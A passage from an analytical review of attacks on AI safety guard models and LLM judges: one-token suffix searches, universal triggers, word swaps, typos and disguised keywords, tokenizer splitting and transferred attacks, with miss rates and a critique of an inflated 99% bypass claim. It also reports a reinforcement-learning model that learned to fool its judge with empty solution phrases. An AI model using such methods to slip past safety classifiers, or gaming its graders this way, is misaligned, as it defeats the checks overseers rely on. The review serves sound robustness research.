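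MD-Judge's prompt does not protect a model by itself. MD-Judge missed 78% even with the prompt written for it, while the general model missed 15% with the same prompt. Fine-tuning MD-Judge for moderation may have made it easier to flip, but the two models may have started from different releases of Mistral 7B, so the gap can't be attributed to fine-tuning alone.

Model size explains little of the variation in miss rates. The study contains four pairs of a small and a large model from the same series. In three of them, the larger model missed more prompts with one token: 13% against the smaller model's 8% for Granite Guardian 3.1, 54% against 44% for Llama Guard 3, and 61% against 53% for ShieldGemma. In Granite Guardian 3, the larger model missed fewer, 32% against 41%. None of these gaps is large for samples of 100. The results don't suggest that somewhat larger guard models are more robust,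 but models much above 10 billion parameters might behave differently, and Bassani and Sanchez lacked the hardware to test them.

It is unclear why Llama Guard 2 did so much worse than Meta's other versions. With the token added, it missed 97%, compared with 42% for the first version and 54% for the 8-billion-parameter model of the third generation. In Liu and colleagues' experiment with a blank input, Llama Guard 2 favoured "safe" more strongly than the first version did, so it may return to that verdict more easily when something disrupts its processing of the message. But this can't fully explain the result, because Llama Guard 2 caught 92 of the 100 prompts when nothing was added, more than the first version did.

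### How precise the rates are

The percentages are rough estimates because each is based on 100 prompts. Llama Guard 3 8B's 54% has a 95% confidence interval of 44% to 63%, calculated with Wilson's method, a standard formula for the uncertainty of a percentage. Granite Guardian 3.1 2B's 8% has an interval of 4% to 15%, which includes the larger version's 13%. The table therefore supports the claim that the two Granite Guardian models differ from Llama Guard 3 8B, but it doesn't support ranking one Granite Guardian model above the other.

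The overall average is less precise than 1,500 independent trials would make it, because all 15 models were tested on the same 100 prompts. A blunt request that every guard recognizes by a wide margin will tend to stay flagged on all 15 models, and a milder one will tend to be flipped on most of them. If the set had contained ten more blunt requests, the token's success rate would have been lower on every model.

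The published totals put rough limits on the effect. If the outcomes were independent, the average for these 15 models would have a 95% margin of error of about ±2 percentage points. If the models agreed completely on which prompts are easiest to flip, so that a guard with 54 misses failed on the 54 easiest, the margin would be about ±6 points. The real margin is probably somewhere in between, and could be calculated from the verdicts for each prompt.

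Both figures describe only these 15 models. The average for guards in general is more uncertain because the models differ so much from one another. If the 15 were a random sample of all guards, that average could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 60%. But they aren't a random sample, since six have Llama Guard in their names, four come from IBM and three derive from Mistral 7B. Leaving out one family can change the average considerably. Without Granite Guardian, for example, it is 52.2%.

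### What the search may have missed

A failed search may have missed a token that works, so 44.5% is a minimum for how often an ideal attacker with the weights would succeed. An attacker without the weights may succeed less often.

Bassani and Sanchez don't report their search settings, which affect how far their result falls below the true worst case. Such settings can have a large effect. Chen and colleagues attacked the chat model Llama-3-8B-Instruct behind a filter that rejects improbable text. Their search succeeded on 88% of 50 prompts within 100 rounds, and on 99% within 500. When they changed one feature of the 100-round search at a time, the success rate fell to between 8% and 43%. In one of these variants, three runs that differed only in their random starting point succeeded on 42%, 82% and 4% of the prompts.

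Those suffixes were longer and the target was a chat model, so the numbers don't transfer to single tokens and guards. A search over one slot can go wrong in far fewer ways, but it can still leave tokens untried. With 512 candidates in each of 100 rounds, the budget in these comparisons, a run tests at most 51,200 tokens, fewer than half the entries in a vocabulary of 128,000. Some of the differences between guards might therefore come from how well the gradient guided the search. Granite Guardian 3.1 2B might have flipping tokens for many more than eight prompts, and Mistral's 15% might partly reflect a prompt under which the gradient is misleading.

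Because there is only one slot, an exhaustive search could settle this question. At the 100 runs a second assumed earlier, testing all 128,000 tokens on all 1,500 combinations of model and prompt would take about three weeks on one machine.

One of Chen and colleagues' comparisons suggests an error in the opposite direction. When they stopped requiring the search's tokens to match the ones the tokenizer produces from the typed text, the success rate fell from 88% to 9%. Bassani and Sanchez don't say whether they converted each suffix to text and back to tokens before recording the verdict. If they didn't, some of the 668 misses might not occur when someone types the token into a chat window.

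### Who could do this

An attacker can download the weights of Llama Guard 3 8B, so the attack's need for them is less of an obstacle when an operator runs the model unmodified. The attacker may still lack the operator's version of the policy and instructions, and the two Mistral entries suggest that this part of the input can change the results greatly. Bassani and Sanchez didn't test whether a token found under one prompt still works under another.

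They also ran a separate search for every prompt, so their rates apply to an attacker who repeats the search for each request. The rates don't show how many of the 668 misses came from the same few tokens.

Bassani and Sanchez left out commercial moderation services such as OpenAI's Moderation API and Perspective API. Outsiders can't run a gradient search on these services, so the public doesn't know how often the attack would succeed against them under the study's conditions. The study also covers only English.

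Bassani and Sanchez treat failures on a test of only 100 blatant requests as good evidence of a weakness, but they don't take good results as proof that a guard is robust, especially on requests that are harder to recognize. The prompts have also been public since 2023, so some guards may have been trained on them. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guards and found that all did considerably worse on new prompts than on those from public benchmarks. Accuracy for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard fell from 91.0% to 33.8%. If prior exposure also widened the guards' margins on SimpleSafetyTests, verdicts on new requests of equal severity would flip more often than the table indicates.

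### Replications

As of October 2026, no one seems to have replicated the one-token test on the guards of 2025 and 2026. Anyone who tries will have to rebuild the experiment. Bassani and Sanchez write that they may share their materials only after researchers have largely fixed the weaknesses, and the Joint Research Centre's public record of their paper lists no data or code. Withholding the tokens is understandable, but it means the 44.5% figure rests on a single team's unpublished search.

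Young's study tests newer guards, including Qwen3Guard, on 1,445 prompts in 21 attack categories. Those prompts are fixed, though, and replicating the single-token experiment would require a new search against each guard.

The closest later result is for a small text classifier. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) fine-tuned DeBERTa, a compact language model that outputs a score instead of writing a verdict, and attacked it with GCG on 100 prompts. After the attack, 49 prompts scored as safe. Two of those had also scored as safe before the attack, so Leong counts 47 successes, with a 95% interval of about 38% to 57%. The 44.5% figure is not corrected in this way. Of the prompts that the classifier originally caught, the attack flipped at least 48%.

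That figure is close to Bassani and Sanchez's average, but this may be a coincidence, since their 15 models vary widely and much depends on the search. More usefully, the result shows that a classifier of the oldest design is vulnerable to the same kind of attack. Ready-made jailbreak templates had succeeded against Leong's fine-tuned classifiers only 1% of the time, a contrast similar to the one in MD-Judge's results.

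## Controlled experiments: tokens that change the verdict on many inputs

Bassani and Sanchez searched for a new token for every prompt, so their 44.5% doesn't show how often any one token works across prompts. The test for a universal token is harder, because the token has to flip the verdict on messages that weren't used to choose it. Most of the evidence on universal tokens comes from related models, namely small classifiers that sort news stories, reviews and hate speech, and models that grade answers to maths questions. Many of the highest published rates come from studies that count an input as flipped if any string in a pool works, or that let the string replace the whole text.

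### Early universal attacks

Gröndahl and colleagues (2018) studied how adding a benign word such as "love" to a hateful message can help it evade detection in *All You Need is "Love"*. This may work because "love" is presumably more common in the training data's harmless messages than in its hate speech.

A year later, *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) defined the general case as a universal trigger, a sequence of tokens that makes a model give a particular prediction when added to any input from a dataset. One test used models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. For pairs where it does, triggers lowered the models' accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55%, overturning at least 99% of the previously correct verdicts. Wallace and colleagues needed full access to one model to find the triggers, but the triggers also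 worked on other models in every task they tried. The experiments also confirmed that the sentence-comparison models relied on biases in their training data.

Early triggers often looked like strings of unrelated words, and *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) points out that simple checks can easily detect them. These checks are not enough on their own, because *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) describes triggers that look natural to human readers and still fool classifiers.

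*A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) also covers a result by Gao and Oates that is closer to the idea of a decision direction. They found a single small vector that, when added to every token's embedding, causes a classifier to mislabel natural text. The classifier therefore has a weakness across many inputs, but the vector may not correspond to any token, so an attacker may not be able to exploit it by typing.

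### How many verdicts one word can flip

*Single Word Change is All You Need* (Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues, 2024) starts from the finding that many successful attacks on text classifiers changed only one word, though the three existing methods behind them could change several. On film reviews, one word was enough in 49% to 67% of the successful attacks, depending on the method. The same words also kept recurring. For example, inserting "online" repeatedly changed the label of business stories to technology.

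They define two measures, which are easiest to follow in a grid with a row for each sentence and a column for each word in the classifier's vocabulary. Only sentences that the classifier labels correctly go into the grid. A cell counts as a flip if the classifier gets the sentence wrong when the column's word replaces one of the sentence's own words, in whichever position works. A word's flip capability, κ (kappa), is the share of flips in its column. The classifier's robustness to single-word changes, ρ (rho), is the share of cells in the whole grid that are not flips. It follows that

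ρ = 1 − (average κ over the vocabulary)

Here is an invented grid with five sentences and a vocabulary of four words:

| Sentence | Word A | Word B | Word C | Word D | Any of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | flip | – | – | – | flip |
| 2 | flip | – | – | – | flip |
| 3 | flip | – | – | – | flip |
| 4 | – | flip | – | – | flip |
| 5 | – | – | flip | – | flip |
| Share flipped | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0% | 100% |

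The best single word flips 60% of the sentences. The average word flips 25%, so ρ is 75%. But an attacker who can choose a different word for each sentence succeeds on every sentence. Bassani and Sanchez measured a rate like the one in the last column, though they appended tokens instead of replacing words.

Xu and colleagues trained two small language models, BERT and DistilBERT, to classify news by topic, classify two sets of sentences by sentiment, and detect hate speech. For BERT on news and film reviews, they tested every combination of word and text, which took 197 hours for the news and 115 for the reviews on one graphics processor. The average word could flip the classification of 9.1% of the news stories and 16.2% of the reviews. The vocabulary has about 30,000 words, so about 2,700 of them could flip the average story and 4,900 the average review. The top 0.1% of the vocabulary,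 about 30 words, could flip as many as 38.7% of the stories and 49.4% of the reviews.

These numbers include many changes that wouldn't count as flips for a safety classifier, because κ ignores meaning. Replacing "dull" with "brilliant" in a film review may change the correct label too. The new word also isn't always the cause of the change. As many as 95% of the words in the vocabulary could each flip at least 6.5% of the stories and 12.4% of the reviews, and it is unlikely that nearly every word pushes the classifier toward the wrong label. More plausibly, the label of some sentences depends on one word and changes when almost anything replaces it. Deleting each word in turn would show how many sentences flip for this reason. An appended token removes nothing, so its κ would probably be lower.

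For the other datasets, Xu and colleagues estimated the grid with a gradient-guided search that stopped after a long run of failures. The search can miss flips, so the estimated ρ is an upper limit. On news, the estimate was 91.5% and the exact value was 90.9%. On film reviews, the estimate was 86.4% and the exact value was 83.8%.

They also ran an attack that takes meaning into account. It used only the 50 words with the highest κ and changed one word in each test sentence. A change counted as a success only if a separate model rated the old and new sentences as similar. The table gives the results for BERT, with the estimated ρ.

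| Dataset | Accuracy | Robustness (ρ) | Success of the one-word attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 93.7% | 91.5% | 82.7% |
| Film reviews | 87.7% | 86.4% | 93.5% |
| Sentiment of short sentences | 80.6% | 74.7% | 82.1% |
| Hate speech | 94.5% | 72.6% | 92.1% |

The success rate, like a conditional flip rate, counts only sentences that the classifier had labelled correctly. Human annotators judged that 87% of the altered news stories and 93% of the altered reviews still fit their original label. If those shares apply to all the successes, excluding the texts that no longer fit lowers the rates to about 72% for news and 87% for reviews.

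The news results show that one classifier can have both a high ρ and a high attack success rate. More than 90% of the cells in the grid are not flips, but most stories are flipped by at least one of the 50 words. A high ρ therefore doesn't protect an operator from someone who can try many words, and attack success can be high even if no single word works often.

Of the four tasks, hate speech detection is closest to what a safety classifier does. BERT was more accurate on this task than on any of the others, but also less robust. The average word in the vocabulary could flip at least 27% of the sentences. DistilBERT's robustness was nearly the same, at 73.8%, and the one-word attack succeeded on 94.2% of its sentences. These rates include harmless sentences flipped to hateful as well as hateful ones flipped to harmless, so they aren't miss rates. The annotators also checked meaning only for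 the news and film-review tasks.

An attacker doesn't need the classifier's weights to use a list of high-κ words. Xu and colleagues give the example of an insider who calculates which words are most effective and leaks them to others.

### Near-empty answers that judges accept

Judges have a similar weakness. In experiments on them, the judge receives a question, a correct reference answer and a response, and decides whether the response matches the reference. A false positive is a wrong response that the judge accepts, which corresponds to a harmful input that a safety classifier misses.

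Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found this weakness by accident while training a language model by reinforcement learning. They rewarded the model whenever the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted its response. The responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The model had stopped solving the problems and wrote only phrases that introduce a solution, which the judge kept accepting.

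Zhao and colleagues then tested ten strings as complete responses to every question in five benchmarks, three on maths and two on broader reasoning. Four of the strings were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The rest were generic phrases or headings that might open a solution, and some are several tokens long, despite the paper's title. None contains an answer, so whenever a judge accepts one, it is a false positive. The table leaves out two judges that they trained to resist such strings.

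| Judge | Average over all strings and benchmarks | Highest rate for one string on one benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% |

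A judge's accuracy on ordinary responses poorly predicts whether it has this weakness. Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B still scored 92.5% and 94.3% on VerifyBench, a public test of judges. Larger models are not consistently safer either. Among seven sizes of Qwen2.5, the smallest had the lowest false positive rate, but its verdicts hardly agreed with those of GPT-4o or human markers. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models best balanced few false positives with agreement, and false positives became more common again at 32 and 72 billion.

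When a response consisted only of a colon, GPT-4o's false positive rate peaked at 24.4%, on the school arithmetic benchmark GSM8K, and averaged 10.4% over all five benchmarks. The highest rates for the full stop and the comma were 12.3% and 3.6%. The paper's text gives a rate of up to 35% for punctuation-only responses, with the colon as its example, but the detailed results don't quite support this, because the 35.9% is for a blank space on GSM8K. GPT-4o's worst result, 53.6%, came from a complete sentence.

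The blank space also serves as a baseline, because it is almost the same as no response. On GSM8K, Llama 3 70B accepted the blank 88.5% of the time and the colon 89.2%, so the colon added almost nothing. In other cases the string matters. On AIME, a set of competition problems, Qwen2.5-72B accepted the blank 17.9% of the time and a one-word heading 90.9%. General-Verifier, a judge trained for this task, accepted the blank on 50.5% of the AIME problems and the full stop on 0.0%, so adding a token can also prevent an error.

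The judge may work out the missing answer from the question and then match it to the reference. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the judge's prompt, Qwen2.5-72B's average false positive rate fell from 87.6% to 0.0% on GSM8K, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on one of the broader benchmarks. Li and colleagues observed this behaviour directly in General-Verifier, which made up answers for responses that contained none and then approved them. They also trained a small model against an unprotected Qwen3-30B judge, and 88% of the wrong responses it accepted were empty.

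Asking a judge to reason before giving its verdict doesn't reliably fix the problem. When Zhao and colleagues did this and took the majority verdict of five attempts, the average false positive rate of Qwen2.5-72B on one benchmark fell from 51.4% to 5.3%, but the rate of Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K rose from 12.8% to 87.6%. Reworded strings can also work. A phrase similar in meaning to one of the ten strings fooled GPT-4o on 16.1% of GSM8K questions, compared with 21.1% for the original.

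These experiments have no direct equivalent for a guard model, because if a colon replaces a harmful request, nothing harmful remains and "safe" is the correct verdict. The results show that one short string can mislead a language model on a large share of inputs, but the rates don't apply to strings added to a harmful message.

### Pools of strings and whole-answer replacement

Li and colleagues tested judges on a much larger scale, using an automated search instead of a hand-picked list. The search looked for short strings to which a language model assigns high probability at that point in the text. These strings resemble ordinary writing or formatting far more than GCG's suffixes do. Li and colleagues counted only wrong responses that a judge rejected without the string, so the results are conditional flip rates.

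The main experiment tested six general-purpose models on four benchmarks, for 24 combinations. In 22 of them, replacing the whole response with a string from the pool flipped the verdict on more than 90% of inputs. The other two combinations reached 69.3% and 79.5%. These figures count an input as flipped if any string in the pool works, so they all belong in the last column of the grid.

The median string flipped only 30.3% of the verdicts. The mean was 37.6%, and the top tenth of strings flipped at least 80.7%. These statistics also cover 22 combinations, but not the same 22. The search had selected these strings as promising, so a string picked at random would presumably do worse.

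The effect of pooling is clear for Llama 3.3 70B on MATH, a benchmark of school competition problems. The full pool of 936 strings flipped 99.85% of the verdicts, compared with the 32.7% already mentioned for the best single string. If the strings worked independently, a pool of that size would reach about the same total even if each string flipped only 0.7% of the verdicts:

1 − (1 − 0.007)^936 ≈ 99.9%

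A pooled rate can therefore be near 100% even if it includes strings that hardly ever work. The pooled rate applies to an attacker who can submit hundreds of versions of the same response and learn which one the judge accepts. An attacker with a single attempt has about a one in three chance of success on this judge.

Some individual strings flip verdicts on many inputs. On Qwen3-30B, an everyday word followed by a comma flipped 50% to 87% of verdicts, depending on the benchmark, although the judge still accepted at least 99.9% of correct responses. On average, 36.8% of the strings found on one benchmark also flipped verdicts on at least one other, and 10.0% did so on all four.

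A success rate also rises when researchers choose the best string after seeing the results. Li and colleagues found strings using a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and tested them on a 70-billion-parameter model that scores responses from 1 to 5. Without a string, 37.7% of the bad responses scored at least 4. With the strings, they report 80.9%. That figure overstates what a typical string would do, because it averages six rates, each from the most successful of 20 to 31 strings of a given length.

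Replacing the answer had an even larger effect than pooling on some judges. In a separate test, Li and colleagues kept a short wrong answer and appended one string to it. Without a string, the judges accepted at most 2% of these answers. The table compares the two settings, averaged over the four benchmarks. In both columns, a verdict counts as flipped if any string in the pool flips it.

| Judge | String replaces the response | String follows a wrong answer |
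|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge | 86.3% | 58.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 90.6% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100.0% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100.0% | 8.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.8% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.6% | 3.5% |
| Multi-sub RM | 6.2% | 0.0% |

The two tests aren't perfectly comparable because the appended test used far fewer questions and, for most of the general-purpose models, only the strongest few hundred strings. But smaller pools can't explain the whole drop, since Qwen3-30B was tested on about 830 strings in the appended test and still fell from 100% to 23%. Evidently, the judge is more likely to reject a response when it contains a visible wrong answer.

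No single string can flip more verdicts than the pool that contains it, so the best appended string has an average flip rate of at most 3.5% on Qwen2.5-7B, even though the same judge appears highly vulnerable in the replacement test. Flip rates also vary widely between the benchmarks being averaged. For Llama 3.2 3B, the appended pool flipped 62% of the verdicts on AIME and 2% on GSM8K.

The two judge studies report conflicting results for some specialized judges. Zhao and colleagues found that on MATH, Omni-Judge accepted a blank response 49.4% of the time and General-Verifier 66.8%. Li and colleagues used the earlier study's ten strings as a baseline on the same benchmark, and all ten together flipped 0.01% of Omni-Judge's verdicts and 0.00% of General-Verifier's. Different wording around the response could be one reason for the gap, and may also explain the Mistral 7B result in Bassani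 and Sanchez's test.

General-Verifier also did well against the large pool, with flip rates below 4%, but Li and colleagues had found those strings by searching other models. Ten other strings that imitated the layout of General-Verifier's own prompt flipped 32% of its verdicts on MATH. A low flip rate for strings found on other models is therefore weak evidence that a judge is robust.

### The claim of a 99% bypass

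In March 2026, these experiments reached the security press as an attack on guardrails. *Auditing the Gatekeepers*, a report by Unit 42, the research lab of the security company Palo Alto Networks, presents the search tool as a way past AI judges that enforce safety policies. It claims a 99% success rate "in bypassing controls" across open-weight business models, specialized reward models and very large models, but doesn't give the number of attempts or the rate for any one model. Infosecurity Magazine repeated the 99% figure and added commercial models to the list of affected models, though Unit 42's list doesn't include them.

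The research paper behind the tool tests judges that mark responses as correct or incorrect, so it doesn't show a 99% bypass of safety gates. Li and colleagues state that they did not try to get past safety filters, and they list harmful content and proprietary systems as outside the paper's scope. The 99% probably refers to the two most vulnerable judges, Omni-Judge and Qwen3-30B, before retraining. In that test, any string from a pool could replace the entire response.

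The 99% figure is too broad even as a claim about correctness, because three of the four specialized judges in the paper stayed below 11% on every benchmark. In Unit 42's example of a safety bypass, the attacker appends a string to prohibited content. The closest measurement in the paper is the appended test, where pooled rates for wrong answers to questions ranged from 0% to 58.1%.

Unit 42 also writes that the tool interacts with a model strictly as a user would, but the search relies on the judge's scores for "yes" and "no", which an ordinary chat user doesn't see. Unit 42 may have tested safety gates separately without publishing the details. To assess such a test, readers would need the number of harmful messages, the success rate for each model and the number of strings the attacker could try.

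There is less public evidence on universal tokens for guards themselves. *EchoGram* (Schulz and Yeung, 2025), a report by the security vendor HiddenLayer, shows examples of short sequences that flip the verdicts of guards and other safety classifiers on several prompts, but gives no average success rate.

Testing every appended token on every harmful request, in a grid like the one Xu and colleagues built, would show how often one token works against a guard. Bassani and Sanchez's search has already produced candidate tokens, one for each of 100 prompts on each of 15 models. Trying each token on the other 99 prompts would take about 150,000 runs, or 25 minutes at the 100 runs a second assumed earlier.

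## Tests without access to the weights: small edits and transferred attacks

Bassani and Sanchez needed each guard's weights to find their tokens. Someone who can only send text has to edit a message blindly, learn from the verdicts that come back, or prepare an attack on a model they can download and hope it also works on the target guard. Researchers have measured all three approaches, mostly with edits larger than one token. Miss rates range from almost zero to 100%, depending on the guard, the edit and the number of tries.

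### Typos and disguised keywords

In the same study, Bassani and Sanchez made edits that require no knowledge of the guard. A program picked out the keywords in each of the 100 unsafe prompts, and the researchers put one typo into every keyword. They tried four kinds of typo (a missing letter, an extra letter, a letter replaced by one from a neighbouring key, or two letters swapped) and a mix of the four. In a second test, they disguised every keyword in one of six ways, such as breaking it up or using look-alike symbols.

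The table shows the share of unsafe prompts each model missed when the attacker could use the most effective typo or disguise for each prompt. The last column shows the share of 100 harmless prompts each model flagged when the keywords contained mixed typos.

| Model | Missed as written | Missed with best typo | Missed with best disguise | Harmless but flagged, mixed typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
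| Granite Guardian 3 2B | 1% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Granite Guardian 3 8B | 0% | 2% | 2% | 11% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 1% | 1% | 7% | 10% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 1% | 5% | 4% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 1% | 20% | 32% | 0% |
| Llama Guard Defensive | 0% | 24% | 30% | 3% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 8% | 50% | 65% | 0% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 28% | 48% | 64% | 0% |
| Mean of all 15 (arithmetic) | 7.1% | 31.3% | 41.5% | 6.0% |

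The paper's text gives 30% for Llama Guard 3 8B with the best disguise, but its results table has 32%. The 30% figure is for Llama Guard Defensive.

To reach the 20% or 32% rate, an attacker would have to try every version of a prompt and learn which one got through. Each kind of typo on its own made Llama Guard 3 8B miss between 6% and 13% of prompts, and each disguise on its own made it miss between 2% and 22%.

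With the best disguise, the average miss rate is close to the 44.5% for one optimized token, and seven of the 15 models missed more prompts with the disguise than with the token. But the disguise changes far more of the message than the token does. Bassani and Sanchez tested only the guards. They point out that most language models can understand text altered in these ways, but some of the disguised requests might not have produced a useful answer.

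Granite Guardian's low miss rates come with many false alarms. No model outside that family flagged more than 3% of the harmless prompts with any kind of typo. With one of the disguises, Granite Guardian 3.1 8B caught every harmful prompt but also flagged 92% of the harmless ones, so it barely distinguished between them. With mixed typos, Llama Guard 3 8B caught 92% of the harmful prompts and flagged no harmless ones, a better separation than any Granite model achieved. Most people make fewer typos than one in every keyword, but flagging a tenth of harmless, badly typed messages is still a problem for operators who worry about false alarm rates below 1%.

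A guard that tends to flag odd spelling can still miss a harmful prompt containing an optimized token. Granite Guardian 3 2B caught every misspelt harmful prompt but missed 41% when the search added one token.

Bassani and Sanchez also rewrote the unsafe prompts by hand as euphemisms and hints, with normal spelling. The average miss rate was 30.5%, and Llama Guard 3 8B missed 32%. The Granite models missed only 3% to 9%, so their advantage can't come entirely from flagging misspellings. The test had no matching set of harmless euphemisms, so it didn't measure how often the models wrongly flag such prompts.

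The harmless prompts matter most for interpreting the cipher tests. With one cipher, Granite Guardian 3 2B flagged every prompt, harmful or harmless, and the 8-billion-parameter version flagged none. Neither model's verdict depended on the request, even though their miss rates were 0% and 100%.

Linear probes like the one in Anthropic's system can have a similar weakness. *Latent Undertow* (2026) examines a probe that reads a single position and finds that ordinary typos, capital letters and punctuation near the end of the text disrupt it. Even after retraining on such edits, the probe caught 93.8% to 98.0% of its targets, depending on the edit, at a 1% false alarm rate.

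### Six detectors, including a commercial one

In *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) tested six classifiers with the narrower job of detecting jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions meant to make a language model do something its operator didn't intend). Five are open models. The sixth, Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield, is a commercial service that returns only a label.

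The researchers used 78 jailbreaks and 476 prompt injections. They altered the characters of each prompt in 12 ways, without feedback from the detector. They also applied eight older methods that rank words by their influence on the detector's verdict and change the most influential ones, checking the verdict as they go. The table shows the average share of prompts that each detector missed.

| Detector | Jailbreaks, unedited | Characters edited | Words edited | Injections, unedited | Characters edited | Words edited |
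|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Prompt Shield | 10% | 60% | 13% | 41% | 72% | 63% |
| Protect AI v1 | 1% | 51% | 24% | 62% | 77% | 95% |
| Protect AI v2 | – | – | – | 16% | 20% | 68% |
| Meta Prompt Guard | 0% | 73% | 13% | 0% | 70% | 3% |
| Vijil Prompt Injection | 0% | 92% | 36% | 1% | 88% | 15% |
| NeMo Guard Jailbreak Detect | 13% | 73% | 65% | – | – | – |

The attack success rates that Hackett and colleagues report include prompts that the detector also missed unedited. The rate for Protect AI v1 is 95%, for example, but it had already missed 62% of injections before any edits. Azure Prompt Shield missed eight of the 78 jailbreaks unedited, about ten with the average word edit, and about 47 with character edits. Meta Prompt Guard caught nearly everything unedited, so it had originally caught almost all the prompts that it missed after character edits.

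The unedited column for injections is only an approximate baseline because its percentages are consistent with the full set of 650 prompts, before the researchers reduced it to 476 by removing the jailbreaks.

The averages also combine very different edits. The weakest character edit got 8% of jailbreaks past the detectors on average, and the strongest got all of them through. Hackett and colleagues attribute such differences to the detectors' training data and to how they encode text. A character that is rare in or absent from a detector's training data can hide a word from the detector, even if the language model behind it still reads the word correctly. Word edits mostly did worse on jailbreaks than on injections. The researchers explain that jailbreaks tend to be long, so one changed word matters less.

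Some of the successes may not be flips. In one example, the edited prompt asks for "specific" rather than "sensitive" information about a patient, which is arguably a milder request. Hackett and colleagues checked whether edited prompts still worked but say this needs more rigorous measurement. They informed the vendors between February 2024 and April 2025, so current products may behave differently.

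### How the tokenizer affects exposure

A small edit can have a large effect if it changes how the tokenizer splits a word. *TokenBreak* (Schulz, Yeung and Evans, 2025) describes an attack that breaks up revealing words in this way while leaving them readable. The paper also finds that vulnerability to the attack depends heavily on the type of tokenizer.

They compared three types on nine small classifiers, three each for prompt injections, spam and toxic comments. Each classifier received 1,000 harmful samples. The table gives conditional flip rates.

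| Tokenizer | Prompt injections | Spam | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordPiece | 11.9% | 78.9% | 76.1% |
| BPE (byte pair encoding) | 2.1% | 4.3% | 25.3% |
| Unigram | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

WordPiece and BPE build a word's tokens from left to right, so a changed letter can alter every token after it. A classifier that has learned to react to an insult as one token may then receive three meaningless fragments. Unigram chooses the most probable way to split the whole word, so it is more likely to keep the insult as one token.

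Operators usually can't change the tokenizer of a trained model, but Schulz and colleagues got part of the benefit of doing so by splitting the text with a Unigram tokenizer first and then translating the pieces into the classifier's own tokens. The average flip rate of the six WordPiece and BPE models fell from 33.1% to 12.6%, but the improvement was uneven. The WordPiece spam filter's flip rate fell from 78.9% to 29.7%, while the BPE spam filter's barely changed.

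The nine classifiers also differ in their underlying models and training, so the tokenizer may not explain the whole gap between types. But the translation experiment changed only how the text was split, so it is better evidence that the tokenizer matters.

Unigram doesn't protect against all character edits. Three of the detectors in Hackett and colleagues' study derive from DeBERTa, which Schulz and colleagues associate with Unigram. Two of them missed between 51% and 77% of prompts with edited characters.

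### Attacks prepared on another model

An attack found on one model transfers if it also works on another. If attacks transfer, an attacker could search for a token on a downloaded guard and use it against a commercial one. A single token may fail to transfer because the second model's vocabulary doesn't contain it, so the same text becomes several tokens. Even if both vocabularies contain it, it may shift the margin differently because the models have different weights. Guards that share a base model or training data are more likely to share weak spots. Bassani and Sanchez didn't try the tokens they found on one guard against the others, so their study doesn't show how often such tokens transfer.

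Hackett and colleagues tested a limited form of transfer against Azure Prompt Shield. They ranked the words of each prompt by their influence on Protect AI v2, which returns confidence scores, and then edited the highest-ranked words. Azure's average miss rate rose by about six percentage points for injections and less than two for jailbreaks. The 33% improvement listed for one method on jailbreaks was an increase from nine misses to 12. An attacker can evidently use a stand-in model to choose which words to edit, though the gain was small.

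Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, compared a direct attack on Llama Guard 2 with attacks transferred from smaller models. The direct attack, which used gradients, succeeded on 1,609 of 2,000 machine-written statements about minority groups (80%). Llama Guard 2 judged only about 69% of similar statements correctly without an attack, so the successes must include some statements it already got wrong. If they include all of its original errors, the attack overturned about 72% of its correct verdicts. The successes also include harmless statements that the attack made it call toxic, so 80% isn't the share of toxic statements it missed.

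The direct attack adjusted the embeddings of the user's text. The adjusted embeddings may not match any real tokens, so someone who can only send text may not be able to reach the 80%.

Furniturewala and Zubiaga tested transfer by giving Llama Guard 2 texts they had altered to fool four classifiers based on the small language models BERT and RoBERTa. Only 1.8% to 14.6% of the alterations turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, which they describe as negligible. But on toxic texts, where a wrong verdict is a miss, the rates were between 19% and 42%. The two lowest of these rates come from human-written comments. Llama Guard 2 recognized only about 6.5% of the toxic comments before they were altered, so those two rates are based on a few dozen comments at most. On machine-written toxic statements, the rate was 31% for alterations made to fool RoBERTa and 42% for those made to fool BERT.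 A control with random word swaps would show how much of this is due to transfer and how much would happen with any change to the words.

The gap between the direct and transferred attacks therefore has at least two causes. The direct attacker had the target's weights and could move embeddings freely, while the transferred attacks had to use real words.

Fine-tuning a model can also stop an attack from transferring. *Snare* (2026) reports that adversarial suffixes almost never transferred between chat models and their lightly fine-tuned copies, in either direction. But that fine-tuning was designed to defeat suffix searches, so an operator who adapts a guard for another purpose may not get the same protection.

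A guard can also do well on tokens that were never optimized against it. *Reflex-Guard* (2026), a classifier that works on a numerical summary of the whole prompt, caught all 60 prompts containing token noise in the style of GCG. At the same threshold, it caught none of 60 harmful prompts whose requests had a different structure. The first result is encouraging only for operators who expect attackers to reuse suffixes optimized against other models.

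### New requests and added sentences

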